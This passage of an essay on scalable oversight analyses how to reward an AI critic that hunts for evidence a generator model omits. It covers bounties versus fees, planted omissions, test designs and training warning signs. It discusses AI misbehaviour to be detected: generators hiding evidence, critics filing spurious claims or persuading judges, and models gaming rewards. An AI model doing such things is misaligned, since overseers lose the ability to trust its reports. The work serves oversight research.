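If companies are safe only when the regulator invests, a good regulator never has an unsafe company to catch. It loses 1 however large the bounty is, so it stops investing, and the companies become unsafe. The vigilant incentive avoids this because a good regulator keeps its fee. In simulations where regulators and companies copied their more successful peers, many regulators invested under the vigilant incentive, but bounties gave them no reason to.

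The numbers are somewhat unfair to bounties, since 1.2 doesn't cover the cost of investing even when every company is unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, regulators earn more by not investing if companies are always safe, and unsafe behaviour can then return. Unlike companies in the model, A may not see in advance whether B will search a particular file, but over a long training run it can learn how often B searches.

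A bigger difference is that the government in the model always finds out what a regulator missed, while a designer usually can't unless it planted the omission. Suppose the designer plants omissions in 10% of cases, and B finds 80% of them if it searches. If B loses *L* for each one it misses, searching saves it 0.1 × 0.8 × *L*, so *L* has to be above 6.25 to cover the search cost of 0.5. B also needs a fee of at least 0.625 per case to break even. Taking back the fee for one case would therefore be far too small a penalty, because *L* has to be about ten times that fee.

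A bounty of 6.25 for each planted omission would give B the same reason to search. Once the designer is planting omissions, the main advantage of a fee is that it gives B a steadier income. Either way, B gains by guessing when unsure, so rejected claims still need a penalty.

Bova and colleagues also warn that a reputation system can act as a bounty. If the overseer trusts B more in future cases because it has reported many omissions, B has a reason to exaggerate omissions even if the designer offers no reward for reporting them. B's record should include its false claims and the planted omissions it missed.

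### Can critics recognise a planted omission?

Truebit's verifiers see only a code for the answer, so they have to do the calculation to find out whether the answer is wrong. Adviser B, by contrast, reads A's whole submission, which may contain clues that the designer removed something. Page numbers may jump where a report was taken out, or a sentence may refer to a table that is no longer there. A submission that A slanted on purpose may also read differently from an honest one with a page missing.

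If B can spot the planted cases without searching, it can search only those. It would then find most of the planted omissions, but searching any other case would still earn it only about 0.12.

The designer can remove many of these clues by having a copy of A write a new submission that leaves the document out. But the copy may reveal its instructions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model told to give wrong answers sometimes wrote remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The designer should discard submissions like this. It should also keep the copy out of training, because rewarding it for plants that B misses would teach it to hide evidence well.

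To test the planted omissions, the designer can mix them with an equal number that A made on its own, found by auditors with full access to the records, and train a separate model to tell the two kinds apart. If that model is right much more than half the time on new examples, B could probably learn to do the same. If B finds a much larger share of the planted omissions than of A's own, such as 80% compared with 40%, the planted ones are probably either recognisable or too easy.

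### A test procedure

Planted omissions also let the designer test whether the bounty is worth having. A basic test could work as follows:

1. Collect cases where the designer has the complete file and knows the right decision.
2. Measure how important each document is by having copies of the overseer decide with it and without it.
3. Prepare 100 cases with a decisive document missing, 100 with a minor one missing, and 100 with nothing missing. Include some omissions that matter only in combination.
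4. Run every case with no critic, with an unpaid critic and with a paid critic, using a new copy of the overseer each time.
5. Record the share of planted omissions found, the share of claims that are genuine, the quality of the decisions, and the time spent checking.

The critic that isn't offered a bounty should have the same records, instructions and amount of training as the one that is, and the same reward for winning the verdict, so that the bounty is the only difference between them. Without this comparison, the designer might attribute an improvement to the bounty when any opponent would have produced it.

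The overseer may make better decisions because it trusts B, even if it doesn't check B's evidence. *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggests that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the opinions of a better-informed critic, even though the researchers had told it to verify the answer itself. A designer can test for this by adding a condition in which B recommends a decision but shows no evidence. If the overseer does just as well in that condition, B's evidence isn't improving its decisions.

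The table uses invented figures to show how the results might look. In this example, the 100 products with a decisive omission are unsafe and the other 200 are safe. Approving an unsafe product counts as a loss of 30, and rejecting a safe one counts as a loss of 10.

| | No critic | Unpaid critic | Paid critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive omissions found | 0 | 70 | 80 |
| Claims filed | 0 | 90 | 240 |
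| Share of claims about decisive omissions | – | 78% | 33% |
| Unsafe products approved | 100 | 37 | 28 |
| Safe products rejected | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Total cost of mistakes | 3,000 | 1,120 | 1,000 |
| Checking time, at two minutes per claim | 0 | 3 hours | 8 hours |

The overseer makes slightly fewer right decisions with the paid critic (256) than with the unpaid one (262). But its mistakes cause smaller losses, because approving an unsafe product is worse than rejecting a safe one. On these figures, the bounty reduces losses by 120 but requires five more hours of checking.

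However, a third of the products in the test had a decisive omission, and far fewer might in real use. If the true share is 2%, losses from mistakes per 1,000 products would total 600 with no critic, about 270 with the unpaid critic and about 950 with the paid one. The paid critic would be worse than none because it would have 980 safe products to attack. Designers should therefore adjust the results to the rate of omissions they expect in real use.

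A difference between the critics' scores could also be due to chance. If B, the rewarded critic, finds 80 of 100 planted omissions, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 71% to 87%. If the unrewarded critic finds 70 of 100, its interval is roughly 60% to 78%. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 2 points in the unrewarded critic's favour to 22 points in B's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, the designer would need about 290 planted omissions for each critic, or fewer if both get the same cases.

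### Does the scheme reward honesty?

The overseer's accuracy can be misleading even in a large test. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a judge that believes whatever the adviser says. One of the models they tried chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so such a judge would usually be right. But an adviser that started lying would receive the same reward, so the arrangement provides no oversight.

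The agent score difference is meant to catch this. It is the gap between what an adviser earns by arguing for the true answer and what it earns by arguing for the false one. The published results use squared errors (Brier scores) instead of logarithms, which changes the gap in the earlier example from 0.29 to 0.4, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Arrangement | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
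| Judge alone, with the adviser scored on whether it agrees | 1.24 |
| One adviser makes a single argument | 1.23 |
| One adviser answers the judge's questions, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate did best, but its lead over the judge alone was small, because the judge could already answer many of the school arithmetic questions. Extra turns made no significant difference. The judge did worst when it could question a lone adviser, which seems to have made it easier to manipulate. An overseer that has no Adviser B may therefore do worse by questioning A. More persuasive advisers were associated with a larger advantage for the truth in debate, but not when the judge questioned a lone adviser.

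The advisers were 2024 models that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. A model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

The same comparison works for omissions. Suppose A earns 10 if the overseer approves the product and pays 6 if B exposes the failed stress test. If A discloses the test, the overseer rejects the product and A earns 0. If A hides it and B exposes it with probability *q*, A earns

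10(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 10 − 16*q*

on average. Disclosure is the better choice only if *q* is above 0.625.

This gives the designer a target for the planted omissions. If B finds 80% of them and the overseer upholds every genuine claim, A does better to disclose. If the overseer upholds only 80% of genuine claims, *q* is 0.64, which is barely enough to make disclosure the better choice. With the same overseer, if B finds only 71%, the bottom of the confidence interval, *q* is about 0.57 and A does better to hide the test.

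B's score difference is simpler. In the earlier example with a penalty of 5, B gains 3.8 from a genuine claim and loses 2.8 on a spurious one, a difference of 6.6. The designer should calculate the difference separately for each kind of spurious claim, because B will choose whichever kind earns it the highest score. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues similarly suggest looking at a scheme's worst results as well as its average.

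### Warning signs during training and use

B can pass a test and then learn new tricks, so the designer has to keep watching.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Change to make |
|---|---|---|
| B wins more often, but the overseer's decisions don't improve | B has learned to persuade the overseer | Base more of the reward on facts that software can check, or use a stronger overseer |
| B stops conceding, even when nothing is missing | Conceding earns nothing | Reward B for conceding in cases known to be complete, or raise the penalty for false claims |
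| B's objections get longer | The overseer favours long arguments | Limit the length of each claim and let B attach the evidence separately |
| The overseer's own reasoning gets shorter | It accepts claims without checking them | Let A reply, and make the overseer quote the evidence before it rules |
| B opens fewer documents | Searching no longer pays | Plant more omissions |
| B finds planted omissions but misses those that audits uncover | B recognises the plants | Write new ones by a different method |

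The first four signs appeared in DeepMind's experiments with debate training, though not all in the same run. None is proof of a problem. For example, B might win more often because A has started hiding more, in which case B is doing its job. The designer can check this by running the current B against earlier versions of A. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports this kind of test, with each player facing opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, and the generator about 40% of the way through. Their win rate against each other couldn't have shown this, because it can stay level while both improve.

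Shorter reasoning is also an ambiguous sign that a judge is checking less carefully. In the run without a critic, the judge's written reasoning fell from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge itself never changed, so the cause must have been how the generator wrote its solutions. With the weakened judge, however, reasoning got shorter in every version of the experiment, including the one where the generator could reply and the judge still focused on the mathematical details. A designer who sees the overseer's reasoning shrink should test whether it still rejects false claims.

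To track the judge, the DeepMind researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance. Suppose an overseer upholds 40 of 50 genuine claims and 10 of 50 spurious ones. The coefficient is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10)/√(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.6.

Like macro-F1, it gives an overseer no credit for simply upholding everything when most claims are genuine.

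The researchers suspect that how quickly a judge's verdicts get worse may matter more than how good they were at the start, so it makes sense to repeat the test throughout training, using planted cases B has never trained on. If the coefficient keeps falling, the designer can go back to the last version of B from before the decline and change the reward before training further.
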